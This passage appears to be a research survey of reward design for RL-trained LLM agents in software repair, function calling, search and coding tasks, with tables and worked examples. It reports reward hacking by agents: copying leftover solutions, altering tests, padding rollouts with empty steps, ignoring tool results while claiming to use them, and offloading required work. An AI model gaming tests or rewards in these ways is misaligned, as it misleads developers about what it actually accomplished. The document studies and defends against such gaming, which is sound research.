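Pu and colleagues also applied their approach to repairing software. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 problems from real projects and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, after removing every project that appeared in both. The agent made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 80 turns. Its success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. Success means passing the project's tests, which an agent can sometimes exploit without fixing the problem.

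The reward no longer depended only on the outcome. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 and a wrong patch earned 0, but an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch earned −0.2. GRPO's normalisation can greatly magnify this small penalty. If 12 of 16 attempts produce wrong patches and 4 produce none, each wrong patch gets an advantage of +0.58 and each missing one gets −1.73. With a pure outcome reward, all 16 would get 0. The penalty therefore ranks failures, as partial credit does. Pu and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement depends on it.

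*FLARE* (2026) gives more direct evidence that coding agents can gain from denser rewards. It compared an outcome reward alone with one that added a judge model's scores for individual steps, using the same starting model, data and number of rollouts. Training on the outcome alone gave 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the judge's scores raised this by 2.8 points. Adding them also improved results on the other three benchmarks, even though the trainer combined the step scores into one advantage for the whole rollout.

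### When an outcome reward destroys the tool calls

Much smaller models failed in a different way. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 function-calling problems. In one problem, a user wants to book a flight and then post about it on social media. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final data and the required calls are correct for the entire conversation, and 0 otherwise. After training, the smaller model's success rate had fallen from 3.5% to 0%, and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

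The models had lost the format of a tool call. A function-calling model writes special tokens to mark where a call begins and ends and where its own turn ends, and the software can run a call only if these markers are in the right places. Hao and colleagues sorted outputs during training into four states:

- a correctly formed tool call
- an ordinary reply without tool markers
- a polluted output, such as a reply with a stray marker in it
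- a collapsed output with no content, typically a marker that opens a tool call followed at once by the marker that ends the turn

The 1.5-billion-parameter model at first kept tool calls and replies separate. Then stray markers appeared in its replies, and eventually it wrote almost nothing but the empty sequence. Hao and colleagues attribute this to training that made the markers too likely in the wrong places, with no separate signal to preserve the format. They document how the problem spread but don't isolate what started it.

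Once every rollout of a task is empty, the outcome reward gives no signal to correct the format. Only the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward the reference model, and its weight was 0.0001.

However, the models could still choose tools. Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model on ACEBench, a different set of tool-use problems. It scored 0% when it had to write calls in the training format but 24.75% with another format, close to the 26.0% it had scored before training.

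A lack of informative groups can't fully explain the collapse. The larger model collapsed too, although its starting success rate of 12.5% would make 66% of groups of eight informative if all problems were equally hard. The training settings may have contributed. The trainer split each batch of 60 problems into parts of 20, which implies three updates from the same rollouts. Reuse of this kind preceded the largest drop in Pu and colleagues' experiments. Hao and colleagues didn't try fresh rollouts for every update, so their results don't show that an outcome reward must fail on models of this size.

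### Interleaved supervised training and its cost

Hao and colleagues' most successful remedy alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning:

1. The model trains on the outcome reward for 50 updates.
2. The trainer collects the problems on which every attempt failed.
3. The model learns to imitate correct solutions to those problems.
4. Reinforcement learning resumes, and the cycle repeats with the same or a longer phase of updates.

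In another version, a language model also writes an analysis of what went wrong in the failed attempts, and the agent learns to produce these analyses too. The table shows average success in percent.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 17.25 | 0 |
| Interleaved, correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
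| Interleaved, solutions and analyses | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. Interleaving with correct solutions added a little over 3 points at both model sizes, and the analyses helped only the smaller model. The scores come from the end of training, and some of the failed runs had scored higher before they collapsed.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning didn't protect the larger model. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the prompts: during reinforcement learning, an empty reasoning section preceded each action, but the fine-tuning examples had none. Inserting correct solutions into the groups of rollouts and giving the model hints during its attempts also failed, with each method leaving both models at 1.5% or below. Hao and colleagues suggest that such rollouts differ too much from what the policy would write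 itself.

The successful remedy made the models less flexible. These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores on ACEBench, whose tools were new to it:

| Training | Training format (%) | New format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 24.75 |
| Fine-tuning only | 24.1 | 0 |
| Interleaved, correct solutions | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Interleaved, solutions and analyses | 25.8 | 12.0 |

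Every kind of training lowered the score on new tools, even in the familiar format. Models trained on examples lost much more in the new format. There, the model trained with fine-tuning alone solved no problems, and the best interleaved version scored less than half as high as the untrained model. Adding the analyses helped in both formats, perhaps because the model had to explain its choice of tools as well as copy the calls.

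## Search agents: paying for retrieval and for tool use

A search agent can often answer a question without looking anything up, whereas an agent asked to send money through an app has to call the app. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching but still answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, averaged over seven collections of questions. With a good search engine, an agent trained the same way answered 43.0% correctly.

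An outcome reward is the same whether the agent found the correct answer, remembered it or guessed it. Even an agent that searches, ignores the results and answers correctly from memory gets full credit. Many developers therefore reward the search itself, or how the agent uses the results.

### Rewards for format and retrieval

To search, the agent has to write its query between special tags. Jin and colleagues rewarded it for getting this format right:

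- A correct answer in the right format earns 1.
- A correct answer in the wrong format earns 1 − λ.
- A wrong answer in the right format earns λ.
- A wrong answer in the wrong format earns 0.

λ is 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Base" models had been trained only to continue text, while "instruct" models had already been trained to follow instructions.

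| Size and algorithm | Base, outcome only | Base, with format | Instruct, outcome only | Instruct, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14 billion, PPO | 47.9 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| 14 billion, GRPO | 46.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

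The format reward lowered accuracy in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues write that it consistently helps, especially with base models. The three gains of 7 points or more all came from base models, which are the most likely to get the tags wrong. The paper gives one result per setting, so the changes of 1 to 3 points may be due to chance.

They then added 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. They call this an intermediate reward, but it is part of the single reward for the whole rollout, so it is a form of partial credit. With PPO, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 43.4% to 41.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, it rose from 38.2% to 38.5% for the smaller model and fell from 42.0% to 41.0% for the larger one.

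Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, since finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely. The retrieval reward may also have weakened the incentive to read carefully. With λ at 0.4, an agent that has retrieved the right passage earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, a difference of 0.5. Without the retrieval reward, the wrong answer would earn 0.4, and the difference would be 0.6. *SIGHT* (2026) keeps a similar reward of 0.2, but checks for the answer in evidence the agent has extracted from the search results. It also adds 0.1 if the agent searches at all.

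### Well-formed calls before correct answers

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, rewarded the quality of an answer, from 0 to 1, only if the software could read every tool call and the final answer. For readability, a rollout gets −1 if any tool call is unreadable, 0 if only the final answer is unreadable, and 1 if everything is readable. Correct tags add 0.1.

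With GRPO, this reward shifts training from well-formed calls to correct answers without a schedule. Suppose one of eight rollouts has a broken call and scores −1, six are well formed but wrong and score 1.1, and one is correct and scores 2.1. Their advantages are −2.42, +0.17 and +1.40, so training mainly discourages the broken call and slightly reinforces the wrong answers. Once all eight are well formed, the shared 1.1 cancels and the advantages are the same as under an outcome reward.

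The staged reward raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter instruct model on the same seven collections from 38.5% to 39.6% with PPO and from 39.6% to 41.0% with GRPO. It raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.9% with the researchers' variant of GRPO, which replaces uninformative groups with repeats of informative ones.

These gains don't isolate the effect of rewarding well-formed calls. The baseline rewards only exact matches, while the staged reward uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit for a nearly correct answer. The PPO and GRPO baseline scores also match Jin and colleagues' figures on every collection, so they probably come from that earlier work rather than from new runs with Zhuang and colleagues' software. Jin and colleagues' format reward lowered accuracy for the same model.

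### Scoring a step by where it leads

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, graded individual steps instead: writing a query, extracting evidence and answering. GPT-4o explored a tree of possible steps for each question. The score of a step is

Q = average of (correctness of the final answer × α^(number of steps))

over several continuations from that step, with α at most 1 so that shorter routes score higher. If two of four continuations reach the right answer, after three and five steps, and α is 0.9, the step scores (0.9³ + 0.9⁵)/4, or 0.33.

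Apart from the length penalty, this is the Q-value that Jia and colleagues warned against adding up as a reward. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem because they only compare steps taken from the same point, where Q-values and advantages give the same ranking. They collected 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps from 4,603 questions and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, which makes the better step in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

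| Training | Questions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0 |
| Imitating the better steps | about 5,000 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 |
| Preferences between steps | about 5,000 | 34.5 |

The process-trained agent also beat Search-R1, which was trained on the outcome alone with 90,000 questions and scored 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that process rewards are better and need less data.

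The two models differ in more than their reward, though. The process-trained model learned from a fixed set of pairs of steps written by GPT-4o, while the outcome-trained model learned by reinforcement learning from its own new rollouts. Imitating GPT-4o's better steps gave only 23.9%, so access to a stronger model doesn't explain the result by itself, but information from GPT-4o about which steps work may still have helped. The outcome-trained model's jump from 21.3% with 5,000 questions to 32.0% with 10,000 is also suspicious. The lower score is slightly worse than the untrained model's, which suggests a failed or unfinished run. The process-trained model leads the 10,000-question run by only 2.5 points.

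### A reward for each new fact

Later work replaced Jin and colleagues' single check for the answer with a list of the facts that a question requires. Developers often generate training questions by linking facts, so the list already exists. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question about a concert tour, a film and a writer that requires seven facts, including that *Lincoln* came out in 2012.

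A language model finds the turn at which each fact first appeared in the search results. That turn earns 1/7 of a point for each new fact, and finding a fact again earns nothing. For each turn, the trainer adds up later rewards, discounted by 5% per turn, and compares the total with the totals for other turns at which the agent had found the same facts. If there are too few such turns, it uses turns at which the agent had found the same number of facts, and if there are still too few, all turns for the question. Unlike GiGPO, this method doesn't need repeated states, because agents can find the same facts through different searches. The trainer adds half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary outcome advantage.

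Luo and colleagues tested agents on five sets of questions that require searching the live web. These are average scores in percent:

| Reward | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Outcome and evidence, one advantage per rollout | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| Outcome and new facts, credited by turn | 32.3 | 34.3 |

The middle row uses the method from *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which scores the whole rollout on how well its citations cover the required facts. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain from crediting individual turns came from GAIA, one of the five benchmarks, where its score rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. Matching turns by the facts already found contributed little, since comparing each turn with all others for the same question still gave 31.6%.

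Giving the step advantage full weight instead of half lowered the smaller model's average to 29.7%, still above its average with outcome-only training. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on collecting evidence makes the agent worse at combining it. With the outcome reward alone, the agent sharply reduced its tool calls during training, and the added reward slowed this decline.

Finding the required facts predicts success better here than making lookups did for the airline agents. In a sample of rollouts, correct ones found a median of 42% of the required facts, and wrong ones found 26%. The typical correct rollout still reached its answer without finding most of the evidence for it, unless the model that checks for facts often missed them.

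### Rewards for reduced uncertainty

*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the agent's own uncertainty, so it doesn't need a list of facts. It compares the average entropy of the agent's reasoning before and after each tool call. In initial tests, entropy usually fell after calls that a judge model rated useful and often rose after calls it rated useless.

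Their sparse reward multiplies the quality of the answer by the share of calls that lowered entropy:

reward = answer quality × (calls that lowered entropy / all calls)

A rollout with no calls keeps its full answer score. Suppose an agent makes five calls, three of which lower entropy, and gives an answer of quality 0.9. It earns 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. Answering from memory with a quality of 0.6 would have earned 0.6, so the reward favours the worse answer. It also penalises a search that reveals a mistake if the result leaves the agent less certain.

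The dense reward scores each call separately. The score is the answer quality, multiplied by 1 + α if the call lowered entropy. The trainer compares each score with the scores of all other calls for the same question. An extra call doesn't reduce the reward for the others, so the agent has no comparable reason to stop searching.

Li and colleagues tested both rewards on two mathematics contests, where the agent could run Python, and on three sets of search questions. All the agents in the table first had the same supervised fine-tuning.

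| Model and reward | All five sets (%) | Search questions (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome | 38.9 | 50.4 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse entropy | 37.8 | 49.2 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense entropy | 42.4 | 50.4 | 3.99 |
| Llama3.1-8B, outcome | 36.4 | 52.4 | 2.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B, sparse entropy | 36.4 | 50.5 | 1.66 |
| Llama3.1-8B, dense entropy | 39.0 | 53.2 | 3.60 |

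The sparse reward cut calls by about 17% compared with the outcome reward and slightly lowered accuracy on search questions. The dense reward roughly doubled the number of calls. All of its gain with Qwen and most of its gain with Llama came from the mathematics contests.

The paper's headline figures are much larger. It reports that the sparse reward reduced tool calls by 72%, but the baselines made 72% more calls than the agents trained with the sparse reward, so the reduction is about 41%. The baseline average also includes models trained without reinforcement learning, some of which made far more calls. The reported 22% improvement from the dense reward is measured against the same average.

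On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with the sparse reward averaged 0.29 tool calls per question, so it answered at least 71% of the questions without one. With the outcome reward, it averaged 0.57 calls. Making fewer calls did not lower its accuracy, which was 6.4% with either reward, probably because the Wikipedia search rarely helped.

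Training also weakened the link between entropy and usefulness. Before reinforcement learning, useful calls on three sets of web research tasks lowered entropy by an average of 0.025 and useless ones by 0.003. After training with the sparse reward, useless calls lowered it by 0.041, more than useful calls had at the start. The share of useful calls rose only from 14.0% to 16.4%. Li and colleagues see the larger drops as evidence that the method works. But the drops may also mean that the agent learned to become more certain after any search result, which earns reward whether or not the result helped.

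### Searching without using the results

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called tool-call hacking. The agent makes well-formed calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent relies on one tool regardless of the task. Another is that its reasoning can stay the same when someone changes the results.

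The researchers retrained a research agent, DeepResearcher, with an additional source of information and rewards only for format and correct answers. Web searches then made up 94.6% of its calls, and opening web pages made up only 3.2%. This is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent can rely on one tool and still read the results. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the search results with the word "content". DeepResearcher reasoned as if it had found the information, although the paper shows only one such example.

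The proposed remedy makes the agent state, after each tool result, whether the result was helpful and which passages it used. The reward is the average of three scores:

1. **Citations.** A step gets +1 if its statement is consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise.
2. **Sensitivity to evidence.** The trainer replaces the cited passages at one step with irrelevant text. If the probability that the agent calls the result helpful falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is 0.7. For a result that the agent called unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
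3. **The answer.** This score combines correctness with a judge's rating of how well the cited passages support the answer. The weight shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

The agent answered an average of 67.4% of questions correctly across seven collections, compared with 60.2% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt it less, lowering its score on one set of biomedical questions from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

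But the new agent, unlike the retrained DeepResearcher, was first fine-tuned on example rollouts by GPT-5. That fine-tuning alone gave only 41.9%, so reinforcement learning clearly contributed. The comparison lacks a run that starts from the same fine-tuned model and uses only the format and answer rewards.

The reward doesn't fully close the loophole either, because the sensitivity score tests the agent's statement about a result, not its answer. An agent could recall an answer and then cite a passage that agrees with it. The formula can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 in the third score, a wrong answer with perfect citations, a sensitivity score of 0.7 and full support from the cited passages gets (1 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.63, while a correct answer without any search gets 0.8/3 = 0.27.

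*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains an agent with a reward based only on how well several sources support its answer. The researchers warn that the agent may learn to present copies of one original report as independent confirmation. They therefore separate out questions for which all the support comes from one original source, because a high score on these questions must be an error.

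### Rewarding evidence only when it is needed

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow what they read. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, and replaced the fact in the retrieved text that gave the answer. Agents trained in the style of Search-R1, which were rewarded mainly for correct answers, kept their original answer in only about 5% of cases. Outcome rewards therefore don't inevitably lead agents to ignore search results. However, the test doesn't show that the search was necessary, since an agent may trust a document over something it already knows.

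Their own reward deals with necessity separately. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates b, the chance that it could answer without searching. A second one estimates d, the chance that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text. Correct answers then earn

with search: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η if the agent searched more than once

without search: 1 + α × b

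The constants λ, α and η set the size of each part of the reward. If λ and α are both 0.5 and d is 0.9, the reward for a question the agent probably knows (b = 0.9) is 1.05 with one search and 1.45 without searching. For a question it probably doesn't know (b = 0.1), the reward is 1.41 with one search and 1.05 without. Every correct answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one, which is not the case under the sparse entropy reward or Proof-of-Use.

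Averaged over four training runs, a 3-billion-parameter agent correctly answered 45.3% of questions in the Natural Questions collection, using 2.1 searches per question. A version of Search-R1 scored 35.2% with 3.3 searches. On another collection, removing the reward for relying on evidence lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 35.4% and searches per question from 2.8 to 2.0.

The classifiers need retraining as the policy changes, and Cheng and colleagues retrain them every 25 updates. Without retraining, the classifier for reliance on evidence was little better than chance by update 150. It ranked an answer that relied on the evidence above one that didn't only 59% of the time, compared with 88% with retraining. Li and colleagues' entropy signal also comes from the model in training, but their method doesn't correct for changes in that model.

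Human reviewers checked whether answers to 600 questions were correct and supported by the retrieved text. The agent trained with the classifiers passed on 36.0%, about the same as the 35.5% for an agent that Cheng and colleagues trained with GPT-5 as a judge of the evidence. The main advantages of the classifiers over the judge were that the agent searched less and training did not need to call another model for every reward.

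## Coding agents: how tests and step rewards were gamed

A coding agent's final reward usually comes from running tests on its program. The tests only check how the finished program behaves, so they give the same reward whether the agent solved the problem or found a copy of the solution. In one training run, more than 40% of the rewarded attempts used a copy. Rewards for single steps gave agents other ways to earn reward without doing the work.

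### Copied solutions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained 27-billion-parameter models jointly on software repair, command-line tasks, office work and adding features to software. For the feature tasks they built CodeWorld, in which the agent reads a description of a feature and has up to 150 steps to add it to a project. The agent receives an outcome reward with no partial credit, which it earns only if the new feature passes its tests and the tests for existing functions still pass.

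Some environments still contained the original code for the missing feature, for example in leftover build files. In one early run, the agent recovered existing code instead of writing its own in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the agent's real success rate by 75%. Models also found existing solutions during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, so copying can inflate benchmark scores as well as training rewards.

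Copying can spread quickly when tasks are hard. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, explains why. If the model can't yet write a correct program, the attempts that reuse the reference solution are probably the only ones with a positive reward. If only one attempt in a group copies, GRPO gives it a large positive advantage and discourages all the others, however close they came to a correct program. Zhang's team used RLOO, which gives smaller advantages, but copying would still be the only behaviour in that group that training made more likely. Many CodeWorld tasks were this hard. In an initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts at 83% of the tasks.

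*Kevin* switched to a stronger model, which found a subtler shortcut. The model rewrote the simple operations but left the compute-heavy ones, which were the point of the task, to an existing library. *Kevin* then gave a reward of 0 to any program that used the library's versions of these operations.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leftover build files, the spare copies of the projects and the version history that contained the fixes. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that changing a test couldn't earn a reward. They don't report how often the agent copied solutions after these repairs.

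Closing known leaks may not be enough, because agents can still look for shortcuts after developers have removed several of them, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports. The paper proposes a monitor that checks where the agent got its information during the rollout and corrects the reward for suspicious successes. The tests still determine whether the program works, but an agent that passes them may not receive the full reward.

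### Broken tool calls under a lenient grader

The first stage of training, before CodeWorld was added, had a separate problem with its office tasks, such as finding a safe order for restarting scheduled jobs. Each task was scored from 0 to 1, partly by a language model. A score of at least 0.70 earned a reward of 1, and a lower score earned partial credit equal to the score.

The grader penalised malformed tool calls too little. At update 93, one rollout earned the full reward even though the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two updates later, all 256 office rollouts contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of their turns. The reward collapsed soon afterwards.

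Zhang and colleagues changed the grading so that only successful calls counted towards completing a task. They also made three other repairs, each after a new decline:

1. They returned to the model from update 70 and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, down to a minimum reward of 0. Performance declined again at update 146.
2. They returned to update 130, halved the amount of text the agent could write and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50. The reward collapsed at update 187.
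3. They returned to update 170 and ended a rollout with a reward of 0 at its first malformed call. Training then remained stable until update 270.

The minimum reward of 0 may explain why the first penalty wasn't enough. A rollout with ten malformed calls already scored 0, so an eleventh couldn't lower its reward. The final rule gives 0 for the first malformed call, even if the agent would have corrected it and finished the task.

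Each repair kept the earlier ones in place, so the results don't show whether the last would have worked alone. Lenient grading may not have been the only cause. In a later experiment, the model still lost its ability to call tools when each update used only one kind of task, even though malformed calls ended the rollout. Mixing all four kinds in every update prevented this. The small models that Hao and colleagues trained with a strict outcome reward also lost their tool calls.

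### Paying for the share of tests passed

Partial credit for passing some tests can teach an agent to stop at a partly correct program. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on programming-contest problems. The model writes a program, sees one test that the program failed, and tries again. Hidden tests determine the reward.

In preliminary studies, the researchers set the reward to the exact share of tests passed, and the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. They replaced it with steps:

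- 1.0 for passing every test
- 0.2 for passing at least half
- 0 for passing some, but fewer than half
- −0.1 for passing none

Suppose one program passes all ten tests and another passes nine. If the reward is the exact share of tests passed, they score 1.0 and 0.9, so fixing the last fault adds only 0.1. With the stepped reward, they score 1.0 and 0.2, so fixing it adds 0.8.

This changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the agent already has the program that passes nine tests and is considering a rewrite that will pass either all ten or only four. If the reward is the exact share of tests passed, the rewrite has a higher expected reward only if its chance of passing all ten is above 83%, whereas a 20% chance is enough under the stepped reward.

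The two rewards can also push training in opposite directions. The table shows four attempts at the same problem, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

| Tests passed | Exact share | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 (+0.85) | 1.0 (+1.69) |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 (+0.43) | 0.2 (−0.39) |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 (+0.43) | 0.2 (−0.39) |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 (−1.71) | 0 (−0.91) |

When another attempt has solved the problem, a reward equal to the exact share of tests passed still makes nearly correct programs more likely, while the stepped reward makes them less likely. If no attempt passes every test, the stepped reward still favours programs that pass at least half, so the policy can learn from a group of failures.

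The full reward has two smaller parts. One is 0.1 times the change in the share of tests passed relative to the best earlier program. An agent can't collect this repeatedly by breaking and repairing its program, because returning to the previous best earns 0. The other part rewards a valid format and longer reasoning, and deducts 0.9 for an invalid format.

Chen and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary studies and don't compare the two rewards in their main experiments. Their observation still adds to the doubt about the large gain from partial credit in software tasks, since Wang and Ammanabrolu, who reported it, may have used the share of tests passed as their score.

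### Misleading tests

A faulty test can mislead an agent even when it doesn't affect the reward. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, then counted how often a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test. Reinforcement learning raised the count from 229 to 855 for one model and from 61 to 196 for the other. The hidden tests used in training were correct, so the models had apparently learned to rely too much on the feedback they saw.

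The counts overstate the change because they include only programs that also pass every correct visible test, and a model that programs better writes more of those. Before training, the first model's success rate fell by 10% over eight revisions. After training, it fell by 12%. The second model's fell by 17% before training and by 12% after.

Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced the counts from 855 to 85 and from 196 to 119. The first model then improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight revisions, despite the wrong tests.

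*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared related models and found exploits in 13.9% of evaluations of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning from the base model, and in 0.6% of those of DeepSeek-V3, which relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Other differences in their training may also have contributed to the gap.

### Rituals and a penalty-only layer

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, gave coding agents rewards for the whole task, for each stage and for each step. The agent first explores the project and writes a plan. A language model then divides the plan into stages, such as reproducing a fault or checking a repair, and uses Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to write the conditions each stage must meet. Programs test some of the conditions and a language model judges the others. Lean combines the results by fixed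 rules but can't check whether the model's judgments are correct.

The whole-task reward α is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The stage reward β is 1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 otherwise. The trainer combines them as

reward = α + w × β

where w is 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one. The lowest layer checks each step for empty activity, such as repeating a command when nothing has changed, printing fixed text or taking no action. If it finds any, it lowers the step's reward to −1 unless the reward is already lower.

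| Task | Stage conditions | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful rollout always earns more than any step in a failed one. The trainer uses the stage and step layers only when a task's rollouts all fail or at least 75% of them succeed. In other groups, it uses α alone because the outcome already provides a useful signal.

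The penalties exist because an agent can satisfy a judge without making progress. For instance, if a stage requires repeated repair attempts, the agent might run the same test several times without changing the program. The layer can only subtract from the reward, because a bonus for acceptable steps would give the agent a reason to add more of them. Modecrua and colleagues' first airline reward had this weakness because it gave credit for lookups.

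If every rollout fails, however, penalising some steps in a stage can make the others more likely after normalisation, much as Pu and colleagues' penalty for missing patches could favour wrong patches. The agent could therefore benefit from empty activity that the rules don't detect. The rules can also penalise useful behaviour, such as pausing while a server starts.

Wang and colleagues give the repeated test as a hypothetical example, but they observed similar behaviour in training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software repair for 30 updates, with and without the penalties. Without the penalties, the model soon learned to print fixed text and repeat commands that changed nothing. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and total tool calls were 18.7% higher than with the penalties. With the penalties, they saw almost none of this behaviour.

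The model solved 44.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.4% after training without the penalties, and 56.0% after training with them. The stage rewards therefore seem to have helped even while the agent was gaming them. But each version was trained only once, and the 6.6-point difference between the two has a standard error of about 3 points from the limited sample of 500 problems alone.

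Training on the outcome alone did worse than training with the layered rewards. Success on software repair rose for about 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by update 20. On command-line tasks, it improved slowly and unevenly over 80 updates. Training with the layered rewards passed the outcome-only run's best result within 10 updates on software repair and within 30 on command-line tasks.

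This doesn't show that outcome rewards fail on software repair, because Pu and colleagues clearly improved the same base model with a reward based mainly on outcomes, though with different software and settings. The layered method also computes advantages differently, comparing steps only with others in the same stage, and part of its lead may come from that change.

Wang and colleagues also had another language model check 5,912 stage rewards from training, and it judged 4.84% of them wrong. Even with this low average error rate, if the reward judge reliably accepts one kind of unproductive activity, the agent can learn to produce more of it.

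### Gating step rewards on success

A stricter defence, called gating, counts step rewards only when the whole task succeeds. If success earns 1 and each step that a judge approves earns 0.1, a failed attempt earns nothing for its approved steps.

| Rollout | Approved steps | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes the tests | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B: fails | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C: fails | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |

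Without a gate, B earns more than A by collecting approvals. With one, every successful rollout earns more than every failed one.

In code generation, *ReCode* (2025) rewarded a model's reasoning only when its program was correct. Under this rule, the reasoning score rose gradually and the programs improved. When the researchers instead added the reasoning score to the reward for every attempt, the score became inflated and the programs got worse.

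*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) trained a model to write tests that reveal faults. A successful test had to predict the correct result and trigger the fault. The researchers compared giving step rewards to all attempts, to attempts that met at least one of these requirements, and to attempts that met both. When all attempts received step rewards, the model could earn favourable scores for reasoning that did nothing to support its test. The researchers chose to give step rewards only to attempts that met both requirements. The experiment did not involve a long series of tool calls, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

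Verma also recommends a gate on correctness, after a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But even with a gate, an agent can still gain by adding pointless steps to a successful rollout. In the example, a successful rollout with 15 approved steps would earn 2.5, while A earns 1.4. Averaging the step scores instead of adding them would avoid this. A gate also can't stop an agent from copying a solution, because a copied solution passes the tests.

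The main drawback is the loss of signal on hard tasks. If A had failed too, all three gated rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A gate on full success would have had this effect on the 83% of CodeWorld tasks with no success in the initial screening, where developers most need a denser reward.

A developer can make the gate less strict. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), a paper on training software agents, lower-level rewards count only after a higher-level reward passes a set threshold. The stage rewards of Wang and colleagues apply even when every rollout fails, but they are too small for a failed rollout to score higher than a successful one. Their model failed one command-line task at the first three checkpoints they examined, but the share of stages that met their conditions rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of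 7 and then 5 of 6. A gate on full success would have given all three attempts the same reward.

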